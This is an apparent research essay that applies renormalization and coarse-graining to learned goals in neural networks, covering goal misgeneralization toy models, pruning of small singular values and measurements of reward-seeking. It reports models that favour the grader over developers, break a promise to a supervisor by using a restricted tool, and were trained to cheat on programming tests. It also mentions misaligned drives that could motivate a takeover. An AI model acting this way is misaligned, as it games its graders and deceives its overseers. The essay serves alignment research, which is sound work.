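Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. The two goals come apart in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If the first is the intended goal and the second a proxy, a researcher can put the agent in many such mazes and calculate

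c = (share of mazes where it reaches the blue door first) − (share where it reaches the red object first).

The value c = 1 means that the agent always follows the intended goal, and −1 that it always follows the proxy. In the original mazes c has no effect on reward, so it cannot be inferred from training measurements. The researcher therefore needs two kinds of observable, one for performance on the training data and one for behaviour under changed conditions where the two goals lead to different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* emphasizes that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the reward correctly, so checking the reward function cannot replace the second kind.

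A value of c near zero is ambiguous, since the agent may have no preference or may be unable to find either object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates these cases as goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization, and warns that a remedy for one can worsen the other. If an agent plans ahead using a biased measure of reward, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Competence therefore needs its own coordinate, such as the share of mazes in which the agent reaches either object. A coarse description that kept competence but lost c would predict that the agent is skilled but not which goal it would pursue.

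Most goals also resemble more than one other goal. *Explaining inner alignment to myself*, a blog post, points out that many similar goals lead to similar outcomes in normal situations and to very different ones in unusual situations. To avoid a separate coordinate for every pair of goals, Brown and Young give each object in their mazes a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other. The agent chooses each object half the time when the scores are equal, and it chooses the higher-scoring object 73% of the time when they differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. They tested their agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, so 24 scores replace 276 separate preferences.

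Scores work only if the preferences are consistent, because no set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Training did not rule out such cycles, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. But when Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

If a network has no single objective, c can still be measured, but its value depends on the choice of test mazes. The agent might seek doors in small mazes and red objects in large ones. A researcher could track a separate coordinate for each kind of maze, but could no longer use them to predict behaviour in a new kind, which was the reason for wanting an objective. This may be the usual case, since *Explaining inner alignment to myself* considers a messy combination of goals the most realistic result of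 training.

### Two features that almost always agree

The following illustration replaces the agent with the simplest model that can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The target is x₁, so x₁ corresponds to "door" and x₂ to "red". Weights (w₁, w₂) of (1, 0) represent the intended goal and (0, 1) the proxy, and the coordinate c = w₁ − w₂ separates them.

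The two modes are the sum direction, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with a variance of 1.99, and the difference direction, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with a variance of 0.01. Suppose the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and the loss is half the mean squared error. Gradient descent in small steps then gives

w₁ + w₂ = 1 − e^(−1.99t) and c = 1 − e^(−0.01t).

The last column of the table gives the output when the features become opposed, so that x₂ = −x₁:

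| Training time | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Output with opposed features, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 63% |
| 300 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.000006 | 95% |

At time 10 the loss has fallen by 99.6%, but the model relies on the two features almost equally. When the features become opposed, their contributions nearly cancel, and the prediction is only about a tenth of its proper size.

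A small dataset has a similar effect. With a ridge of 1, the model needs 100 examples to learn half of the difference direction. With 10 examples it learns 95% of the sum direction and 9% of the difference direction, almost the same result as training for a time of 10.

Suppose an analyst coarse-grains the model by variance. The first step removes the difference direction and leaves only a multiple of x₁ + x₂. The intended goal (1, 0) and the proxy (0, 1) then become the same coarse model, with weights (½, ½). This hazard is general, because the more closely two goals agree on the training data, the less variance their difference has and the sooner this method removes it.

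Whether c is relevant depends on whether it survives coarse-graining, not on its rise from 0 to 0.95 during training. Training here runs from coarse to fine, so coarse-graining first removes whatever grew last. The illustration shows only this order of removal. With two modes there is no power law, so there is no rescaling rule that would give c a growth factor.

Greenspan and colleagues mention low-variance directions as examples of detail that an analyst might safely discard, but only for a given observable. Changing c from 0 to 1 typically changes the output by 0.07 on the training data, but by as much as the target itself when the features are opposed. If the largest tolerable error is 0.1, the difference direction is therefore safe to discard when the observable is the typical output on the training data, but not when it is the output on opposed features.

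At a correlation of exactly 1, the difference direction has no variance, so training never changes c and the initialization determines the goal. A model that starts with weights of (0.3, −0.2) ends at (0.75, 0.25), while one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), the pure proxy. Both fit the training data perfectly, and neither longer training nor more data of the same kind would change the result.

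A few training examples in which the features disagree make learning much faster. If the features are opposed in 2% of the examples, the variance of the difference direction rises from 0.01 to about 0.05, and c reaches 0.95 at a time of 60 instead of 300. Langosco and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they moved the coin in 2% of the CoinRun levels. But the sum direction still has a variance of about 1.95, so coarse-graining by variance would remove the difference first. That order would reverse only if the correlation became negative. A developer who adds such examples can therefore make the intended goal much easier to learn without making it relevant under this coarse-graining.

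### Along depth

For c to be relevant along depth, later layers would have to amplify the distinction between the goals. Suppose each layer leaves the sum direction unchanged and multiplies the difference direction by a factor g. After 20 layers, the difference shrinks to 12% of its original size if g is 0.9 and grows to 6.7 times that size if g is 1.1. The initial weights determine such factors in a random network, but in a trained network they also depend on what training rewarded. An agent that has only seen red doors can merge "door" and "red" in an early layer without losing reward.

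Amplification also has to be selective. In the chaotic phase, every small difference between inputs grows, including noise. The distinction between the goals would then grow along with many accidental details, so a few coarse quantities could not predict the agent's behaviour.

Even selective amplification would only show which information the network keeps. An agent pursuing doors must carry the door's position through to the layers that choose its movements, so an agent without that information there cannot be pursuing doors. But an agent that has it may still be pursuing red objects and using the door as a landmark. Depth can therefore rule out some objectives, but relevance along depth would not establish that the agent has any particular one.

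### Along width

Width orders a family of networks, so the question is whether the objective changes as the networks get wider. The closest result comes from work on image classifiers that rely on the wrong part of a picture. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) splits each input into a core feature that determines the label and a spurious feature that is only correlated with it, such as a boat and its blue background. To measure reliance on the background, the paper replaces the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and calculates how strongly the output still follows the original label. In the two-feature illustration, this measure equals 0.99 times w₂.

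A network with a random, fixed first layer and far more neurons than training examples provably makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge, even if the designer sets the network's ridge to zero. The neurons' nonlinear function creates this hidden ridge. For tanh neurons, 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, this ridge puts the learnability threshold at about 0.05, five times the variance of the difference direction in the illustration. Doubling the number of examples halves the threshold. Widening the network shrinks only the part of the threshold that comes from the ridge the designer sets.

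In these networks, reliance on the proxy is therefore roughly marginal along width. With a nonlinear function closer to a straight line, the threshold falls to about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappears. Bombari and Mondelli also trained both layers of ReLU networks on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, and found that these networks relied on the spurious feature even with almost no ridge. The theory does not cover these networks because their first layer can learn.

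When the goal and the proxy agree perfectly, c depends on the random initial weights, and the rule for widening the network determines how large this accidental preference is. With a factor of 1/√n in front of the sum over neurons, the preference's typical size does not depend on width, so it is marginal. With a factor of 1/n, quadrupling the width halves the preference, so it is irrelevant. As width grows, networks with different random starts would then become more alike in their objective, but they would rely equally on both features instead of pursuing the intended goal. These predictions come from applying the earlier scaling rules to the illustration, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

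### Along training time

Rewinding training first removes what the network learned late, so an objective could survive to the coarse end if the network learned it early and kept it. Brown and Young found this kind of persistence in agents that learned to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked.

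In their model, the explanation is geometric. When the maze contains only one object, a training stage changes the hidden variables along a single direction, set by that object's features, until the object's total value reaches a fixed level. The variables' components in all other directions keep their earlier values.

Suppose this level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. The agent then trains on a red ring, which starts at 2 because of red. Red and ring share the remaining 2 equally, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1. The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the red ring at 4, and would choose the cross 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. If the two stages were swapped, it would prefer the ring.

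Brown and Young observed strong order effects of this kind when the two goals shared a feature. Across all their agents, however, a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. They also trained each agent from only one random start.

In the two-feature illustration, if the features often disagreed in an early stage of training and always agreed in a later one, the early stage would bring c near 1 and the later stage would leave it there. The objective would then remain after rewinding through the entire later stage. An objective that the network can learn only from subtle late corrections would fade almost as soon as rewinding began.

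### Along dataset size

With a fixed kernel, c becomes irrelevant when the difference direction falls below the learnability threshold. Under the scheme that turns unlearnable modes into noise, removing that direction raises the ridge from 1 to 1.01, so the distinction between two goals would remain in the coarse description only as 1% more noise.

More data or a smaller ridge brings the difference back above the threshold. But developers usually choose the ridge that gives the lowest error on new data from the same source, and Bombari and Mondelli prove that this choice can preserve the proxy. In their linear model, with enough data, the best ridge lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rises with the ridge. The background helps to identify boats from limited, noisy data as long as new boats also appear against blue, so standard tuning gives developers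 no reason to remove the proxy.

The free energy formula, nL + c log n, applies to goals that correspond to separate solutions. Let Δ be the difference between two such goals' complexity coefficients, c. If both goals have the same training loss, the first term cancels and the odds in favour of the simpler goal are roughly n^Δ to 1. With Δ = ½, that is 100 to 1 for 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 for a million. More data therefore makes it easier to predict that the network will learn the simpler goal, whether or not the designers intended it. If the coefficients are also equal, the odds don't change with n and depend on the prior, which in practice often means the initial weights.

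Examples that separate the goals can overcome this preference, but it may take many. Suppose 2% of the examples separate them, the proxy's loss is higher by 0.05 on each, and the intended goal's complexity coefficient is higher by 5. The average loss then differs by 0.001, as in the earlier comparison of a simple and a complex solution, so the crossover is again at about 54,500 examples. If only 1% of the examples separate the goals, the crossover rises to about 117,000.

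In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider this a possible obstacle to alignment, because a Bayesian learner can favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one even when the aligned one fits the data better. If ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning on a growing dataset, a network could implement the misaligned solution for part of its training.

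When the correlation is 1 in the two-feature illustration, the formula cannot distinguish between the two goals. All weights that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit equally well and form one continuous valley that contains both goals. More data narrows the valley, but all points along it still fit equally well.

### Dangerously irrelevant variables

In *Emergence of U(1) symmetry in the 3D XY model with Zq anisotropy*, Lou, Sandvik and Balents (2007) study an example of a dangerously irrelevant variable, one that fades at large scales but still matters there. In their model, arrows on a three-dimensional grid can point in any direction within a plane, and neighbours tend to align. A weak field also favours q evenly spaced directions.

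At the critical temperature, this field is irrelevant when q is 5 or more, and also when q is 4 if the field is weak enough. In *Monte Carlo Renormalization Flows in the Space of Relevant and Irrelevant Operators*, Shao, Guo and Sandvik (2019) found that each doubling of the length scale divides the field's effect by about 5.9 when q is 6, but by only 1.08 when q is 4.

Below the critical temperature, the arrows line up. They could line up in any direction without the field, but the field restricts them to one of the q favoured directions. Lou and colleagues simulated eight favoured directions at a single temperature. The magnetization showed essentially no preferred direction on a grid four arrows wide, but clearly favoured all eight on a grid 32 arrows wide.

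This happens because tiny effects add up. Just below the critical temperature, the arrows behave like blocks whose width is the correlation length. If q is 6 and this length is 10, coarse-graining reduces the field's effect on each block to about 0.3% of its original strength. But the blocks all point the same way, so a larger grid has a larger total bias, and a total well above 1 is enough to fix the direction. Lou and colleagues argued that the total grows in proportion to the number of blocks, and so with the cube of the grid's width, whereas Shao and colleagues found that it grows with the square. Using the square, and ignoring constant factors, a field of strength 1 gives a total of 0.3 on a grid 100 wide and 28 on a grid 1,000 wide.

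Shao and colleagues describe a flow in two stages. The magnet first approaches a state in which all directions are equivalent, then leaves it for one with only q allowed directions. An observer who saw only the first stage would conclude that the field doesn't matter. *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (2025) notes that the field's role in the ordered phase does not affect measurements of finite systems close to the critical temperature, so those measurements would not reveal the mistake.

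Similarly, the difference direction in the two-feature illustration accounts for only 0.5% of the initial loss but determines what the model does when the features are opposed. It becomes important because the data change, whereas in the magnet small effects add up under the same rules. When x₂ = −x₁, the variance of the difference direction rises from 0.01 to 2, while that of the sum direction falls to zero. An analyst who ordered the directions using the new data would therefore keep the difference and discard the sum.

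A slight bias that an agent repeats over many decisions would be closer to the magnet. If an agent chooses the proxy 51% of the time, the expected excess over an even split in 100 decisions is 1, far below the typical random variation of 5. In a million decisions, the excess is 10,000 and the variation is 500. A preference too weak to detect in a short test could therefore determine the result of a large deployment.

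Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features among the reasons a coarse-graining scheme might fail, and conclude that the choice of observables is important. Nobody appears to have shown that a learned objective is dangerously irrelevant. Showing this would require a fixed point, a measured rate at which the objective fades near it, and large-scale behaviour that still depends on the objective.

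### Broad drives and exact goals

Perhaps an agent's broad drives are relevant even if its exact goal is not. The two-feature illustration extends to ten features, each with a correlation of 0.99 with every other. Their common direction has a variance of 9.91, and the nine directions that distinguish them have a variance of 0.01 each. If the target is the first feature, then after a training time of 10 its weight is 0.19 and each of the others has a weight of 0.09. A coarse description would correctly predict that the model follows what the ten features have in common, but not which feature would matter most if they stopped being correlated. For an agent trained on many tasks, the common direction might be a drive that helps with all of them, such as gathering information.

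One of the two main arguments for expecting something similar in real networks comes from the blog post *Alignment By Default*. It argues that networks will use natural abstractions, which are summaries of the information that matters far away, because passing along every detail would take too many resources. The definition of a natural abstraction is close to that of a relevant variable, and the post asks whether human values might be such an abstraction.

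*Value systematization*, another blog post, describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Training itself would then merge many narrow goals into a few drives. These drives might be easier to predict from coarse facts about the training, but they would not necessarily be good. The post presents this process as the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over.

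However, the argument from natural abstractions is about what a network represents to make predictions. A network could represent human values accurately because doing so helps it predict people, and still pursue something else. The maze experiments don't show much merging either. The agents kept separate values for particular shapes and colours, and their preferences generally followed shape more than colour, a known bias of image networks. But they had only one or two training stages, so they had little opportunity to develop broader values.

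A model's broad drives may also not determine what it does in the most important cases. *Explaining inner alignment to myself* imagines an assistant that earns reward for buying a stapler when asked and for refusing a request to kill someone. A user then asks it to pay someone to commit a murder. Its response depends on which training situation it treats as more similar to the new request. "Obey the user" and "obey unless someone would be harmed" share a drive to carry out requests, so knowing that the assistant has this drive is not enough to predict its answer.

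No published work appears to have used renormalization to test the case for broad drives along any of the four axes. A researcher would have to identify a drive shared by many goals, coarse-grain and rescale a family of trained agents, and show that the drive's coordinate grows while the coordinates that separate the exact goals shrink.

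## Testing a choice on trained networks

Researchers can start testing an axis on trained networks without first finding a fixed point. If the axis suits the network, they should be able to remove the variables at its fine end while the behaviour they care about hardly changes. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the observables and the largest acceptable error in each.
2. Remove the variables that the axis places at the fine end, a few at a time.
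3. Measure how far each observable moves, both on the training data and under changed conditions.
4. Repeat the test on networks that started from other random weights.
5. Repeat it with another axis, and with random choices of the same number of variables.

The tolerance has to be set before the test, because an analyst who has already seen accuracy fall from 90% to 86% can decide that four points don't matter. The random choices in step 5 guard against reading too much into a harmless removal, which may show only that the network had weights to spare. Many networks have far more weights than they need, as the digit autoencoder of Berman and colleagues did.

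The two-feature illustration shows why step 3 needs changed conditions. After a training time of 300, its weights were 0.975 and 0.025. The table gives the typical change in the output, relative to the typical size of the target, when an analyst removes one of the two directions:

| Direction removed | Change on training data | Change with opposed features |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.95 |
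| Sum | 1.00 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, each removal passes under one condition and fails badly under the other, so neither direction can be removed if both observables matter. Ordering the directions by variance on an equal mixture of both kinds of data wouldn't help, because both variances would be about 1.

Deletion is also a fairly mild disturbance. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that covers any change confined to the discarded variables, including improbable and catastrophic ones. A removal test can refute such a guarantee but not establish it. For example, reversing the sign of the difference direction instead of deleting it doubles the changes to 0.13 and 1.9, so a problem would show up even on the training data.

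Several random starts are necessary because networks trained from different starts can differ in whether they depend on the discarded variables. If one network in five does, a test on five networks will miss it about a third of the time, and it takes 14 networks to bring that chance below 5%. Averaging across networks can also hide the dependence. For example, two agents with c = 1 and c = −1 average to zero, which looks like indifference even though each has a strong preference.

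How to carry out step 2 depends on the axis. For training time, the analyst can go back to an earlier checkpoint. For dataset size, the analyst can retrain on fewer examples or delete the modes below the learnability threshold. For width, the analyst can only compare the network with a separate, narrower one.

Depth needs more care because a plain network automatically passes the obvious test, which is to check that the information lost by a layer doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the input only through the activity in, say, layer 10, so nothing lost by that layer can affect it. A real test would simplify layer 10 further, perhaps by keeping only its 20 strongest patterns, and compare how much this damages the output with how much the same simplification does at layer 5.

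### Reading a failed removal

Removing small-scale variables can damage an observable. Greenspan and colleagues suggest four possible explanations: the scheme has the wrong scaling direction, the wrong cutoff or the wrong notion of relevance, or a feature is dangerously irrelevant. These explanations call for different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

An axis has the wrong direction when it doesn't follow the network's hierarchy. Removing the supposedly fine variables then does at least as much damage as removing randomly chosen ones, wherever the analyst puts the cutoff. In a milder case, the damage falls along the axis and then rises again near the fine end. Moving the cutoff can't fix a wrong direction, so the analyst needs another ordering.

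A cutoff is wrong when the analyst orders the variables correctly but removes too many of them. In the fixed-kernel network that half learns mode 100, suppose the target's squared size in mode k is 1/k². Keeping only the first 10 modes then changes the output by about 21% of its typical size, while keeping the first 100 changes it by 2%. If the tolerance is 5%, the first cutoff fails and the second passes. When the cutoff is the problem, the error shrinks steadily to zero as the analyst restores variables in order.

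When a notion of relevance is wrong, observables measured on the same data tend to disagree. Suppose one word in a thousand is a number that a language model has to copy exactly, and removing some variables destroys this ability, adding 5 units of loss at each such word. The average loss rises by only 0.005. An analyst who ranks variables by average loss would call the copying mechanism irrelevant, but checking the copied numbers, for example on invoices, would immediately reveal the errors.

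The dangerously irrelevant case is the hardest to recognize, because the feature does shrink under coarse-graining. Greenspan and colleagues explain that such a feature may shrink near one fixed point but grow near another, so setting it to zero can change the structure of the flow. This suggests weakening the feature instead of deleting it. In the magnet with eight favoured directions, a field at a hundredth of its original strength would still fix the direction on a large enough grid, but a field of exactly zero would not. If a network behaves normally with a feature at 1% strength and differently at zero, the analyst should suspect that the feature is dangerously irrelevant and repeat the test over longer deployments, where small biases have time to add up.

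An analyst can rarely tell why a removal failed from a single cutoff. A bad ordering and a slightly too coarse cutoff might cause the same drop in accuracy, and the analyst can distinguish them only by the shape of the accuracy curve over many cutoffs.

### Small singular values in transformers

A common way to compress a network is to delete the patterns that each weight matrix passes on most weakly, which are those with the smallest singular values. This treats singular value as the scale, with small values at the fine end, on the assumption that weak patterns matter least.

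Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this assumption on two language models, Bert and Pythia, by comparing their weight matrices with random ones. In a random matrix with shorter side m and longer side n, nearly all singular values lie between 1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n) times a typical size. This range starts at zero for a square matrix, but at half the typical size for a matrix four times as long as it is wide. In a trained matrix of that shape, singular values well below half the typical size are therefore a sign of learning.

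Staats and colleagues found such values in several matrices. In one of BERT's matrices, the patterns at both extremes lined up with directions in which the network's activity varies, with an overlap above 0.5, where 1 is perfect alignment. For a random pattern in the same 768-dimensional space, the best overlap would be about 0.12.

They then sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the matrices that determine which words the model attends to, deleting smaller values did less damage, which is the pattern the compression rule is based on. In the matrices that expand and contract the signal between attention steps,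 deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

We would expect this pattern if the direction were partly wrong. For these matrices, it may be better to order singular values by their distance from the random range than by size. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* supports this, since deleting the values that depart from the random prediction raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk.

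Staats and colleagues trained two small image networks, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network sorted images into ten categories with 53.5% accuracy, and the other with 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The normal network's accuracy fell to 50%, but the partly frozen network did no better than random guessing. Its frozen layers had learned nothing, so they held no information by the random-matrix criterion, but the trained layers after them relied on fine details of the signal they passed on. A match with the random prediction therefore doesn't prove that a pattern is safe to remove.

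Staats and colleagues trained two versions of another image network, one in the lazy regime and one in the feature-learning regime. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers had a negligible effect on the feature-learning network but clearly reduced the accuracy of the lazy one, even though the lazy one started with lower accuracy (44% against 53%). Ordering by singular value may therefore work in one regime and fail in the other, so anyone testing it needs to know which regime the network is in.

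### Removing before and after fine-tuning

Some earlier researchers found that small singular values were essential in language models, while others found that deleting them improved performance. Staats and colleagues noticed that the first group had fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a specific task) before deleting any values, and the second group had not.

To test whether this explained the disagreement, they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, using five random seeds. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the normal variation between seeds, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The published version reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

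Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works largely through these weak patterns, and warn that compressing an aligned model could erase its alignment. The inference about fine-tuning seems plausible, because in Pythia the strongest patterns had begun to line up with the network's activity within the first 1,000 training updates, whereas the weakest did so only late in training. Deleting small singular values would therefore remove some of the same structure as returning to an earlier point in training. But the two halves of the Bert experiment aren't quite equivalent. A network that loses patterns before fine-tuning has a chance to repair the damage, so the patterns may have been replaceable rather than unimportant. The warning about alignment goes further beyond the evidence, because the fine-tuning task was answering questions correctly, and nobody measured a goal or a safety-related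 behaviour.

Such a measurement would be easy to add. An analyst could fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, delete one tenth of the singular values at a time, and record how often the model still refuses those requests and how well it performs ordinary tasks. If the model stopped refusing but still performed ordinary tasks well, the compression rule's criterion for relevance would be wrong for a safety audit, however well the rule preserved perplexity.

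### Data with a known hierarchy

Researchers rarely know the correct ordering of detail, from coarse to fine, in real images or text. Greenspan and colleagues therefore recommend artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, so that analysts can check whether a scheme's coarse features resemble the true ones.

The random hierarchy model is one source of such data. It expands a label into a string of symbols through several levels of random rules. With three levels and two possible pairs for each symbol, the label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. This takes one random choice at the first level, two at the second and four at the third, so each label has 128 possible strings. If no two symbols can produce the same pair, the analyst can undo the expansion exactly. Replacing each pair with its parent removes the last four choices and leaves 8 possible strings. A second round of replacement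 leaves 2, and a third leaves only the label.

To test an axis, the analyst changes one choice at a time and records how the network responds. Replacing one pair at the bottom with its alternative is a fine change. Switching the choice at the top is a coarse change, which can alter all eight symbols without changing the label. If depth is the right axis for a classifier, the response to fine changes should disappear in earlier layers than the response to coarse changes.

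More training or more data might add coarser structure here, rather than the finer structure an analyst would usually expect. A network can work out which neighbouring symbols belong together from short stretches of a string, but the higher rules link distant symbols, and the network may need to learn the lower rules before it can find them. If so, an analyst who assumed the usual direction would remove the coarse structure when they meant to remove the fine detail.

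The analyst can also plant a second observable, such as a question whose answer depends on only one of the four bottom choices. A scheme that removes those choices still preserves the label but loses the information needed to answer the question, so accuracy on the question falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing. Because the size of this loss is known in advance, the analyst can use it to check whether a tool gives a warning when it discards information that matters.

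Percolation data makes the cutoff harder to choose. Brill has written code that generates data from percolation, the random filling of sites on a grid. Near the critical filling probability, the clusters of filled sites range from tiny to nearly as large as the grid, with no typical size. A good method should find the three clear levels of the random hierarchy model in the example above, but if it reports three clear levels in percolation data, they are probably an artifact of the method.

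If a scheme succeeds on either kind of data, that is modest evidence that it would work on a language model, whose training text may have a different hierarchy or several at once. Failure is more informative, because a scheme that can't recover a hierarchy from data built to have one is unlikely to do better on text.

### Reward-seeking over training time

Some recent experiments follow a goal-like trait through training instead of removing anything. The most direct one is about reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

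Reward-seeking is hard to measure for the same reason as the preference for doors over red objects. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believes. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. They taught a second copy the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies then write different code, each in the style it was taught the grader prefers.

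In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences at a time, which couldn't show whom the model was trying to please. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore had to set the grader's preferences against someone else's.

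The full design had four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. The features in dispute were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Each invented world took about 4,600 documents. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

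They applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the rise was not just a growing sensitivity to authority.

A second experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

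| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column uses log-odds, the scale that Højmark and colleagues chose for their coding results. Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, which limits how much they can change near those ends. An increase of 1 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by 2.7, taking a rate from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance could move the early gap by about 7 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference between the checkpoints.

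The choice of observable mattered. On a separate set of tests, Højmark and colleagues also counted how often two checkpoints from the o3 lineage reasoned explicitly about graders. The rates were 30% and 32%, so this count alone would have shown almost no difference between the checkpoints, and a model can also act on a belief it never writes down.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. Models also recalled the invented facts poorly in some settings, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The rising trend comes from a single training run. In the one attempt to find it elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after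 reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. The o3 trend is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

Coarse-graining along training time goes from the late checkpoint back to the early one, which shrinks the gap from 4.2 to 0.75. The growth of reward-seeking during training therefore doesn't make it a relevant variable. On these numbers, a coarse description of the o3 run would lose reward-seeking, and an analyst who looked only for traits present from early on would miss it.

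### Why varied training might favour general traits

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers expand reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that works in many environments. To see how this could happen, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01. A habit that works in only one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100, and reward-seeking, which works in all of them, starts at 1 to 10,000.

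With a single environment, the habit and reward-seeking both receive all 1,000 updates. Their odds grow by the same factor of about 21,000, so the habit still has the higher odds. Spreading the same updates over 100 environments gives the habit only 10, and its odds barely change. Reward-seeking still receives all 1,000 and ends with odds of about 2 to 1.

A blog post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure such pressures in real training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make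 a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

The argument about variety resembles the case for broad drives, in which training on many tasks strengthens whatever they have in common. But variety is a control parameter that determines which kind of model training produces, and we can't use it to identify which parts of that model are fine detail. Trait Selection Decomposition could still help us choose a scale, because a trait that spreads for a known reason is easier to predict from coarse facts about the training than one that appears by accident.

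### Changing the data or the model size

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the behaviour of their CoinRun agent by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. This changes the mix of data but not the amount, so it can't show how an objective depends on dataset size.

An experiment could test whether data or training time is the limit. One group of agents would train on 1,000 levels with the coin moved in 2% of them, and another on 10,000 levels with the coin moved in 0.2%, so both would see 20 informative levels. In the fixed-kernel theory, what the data can resolve depends on the eigenvalue multiplied by the number of examples, and the eigenvalue of the distinction between the goals is roughly proportional to the share of informative levels. The two groups should therefore end up with similar preferences if data is the limit. If training time is the limit, the first group should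 do better, because a larger share of informative levels makes the distinction faster to learn. Agents aren't fixed-kernel networks, so a result that fits neither prediction would also be informative.

The effect of model size is hard to isolate because models of different sizes usually differ in their training too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but changed far less for the one based on the much larger Kimi K2.5. Redwood judged that the Kimi model had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly, so the difference does not show that larger models are less prone to reward-seeking.

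A fair comparison would train models of several sizes on the same data for the same number of steps, setting the initial weights and learning rates by a rule that preserves feature learning. It would also have to measure each model's understanding separately, since a small model might show little reward-seeking only because it failed to remember the documents or has no clear concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to represent graders, users and developers more clearly, so the measured gap could grow with size even if the inclination to seek reward didn't.

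### Adding the missing coarse-graining

These studies of goal-like traits compare checkpoints, training mixtures or models. None of them does a renormalization calculation, which would involve removing variables from a description, rescaling the rest and tracking how a coupling changes. But their measurements could serve as the observables in such a calculation.

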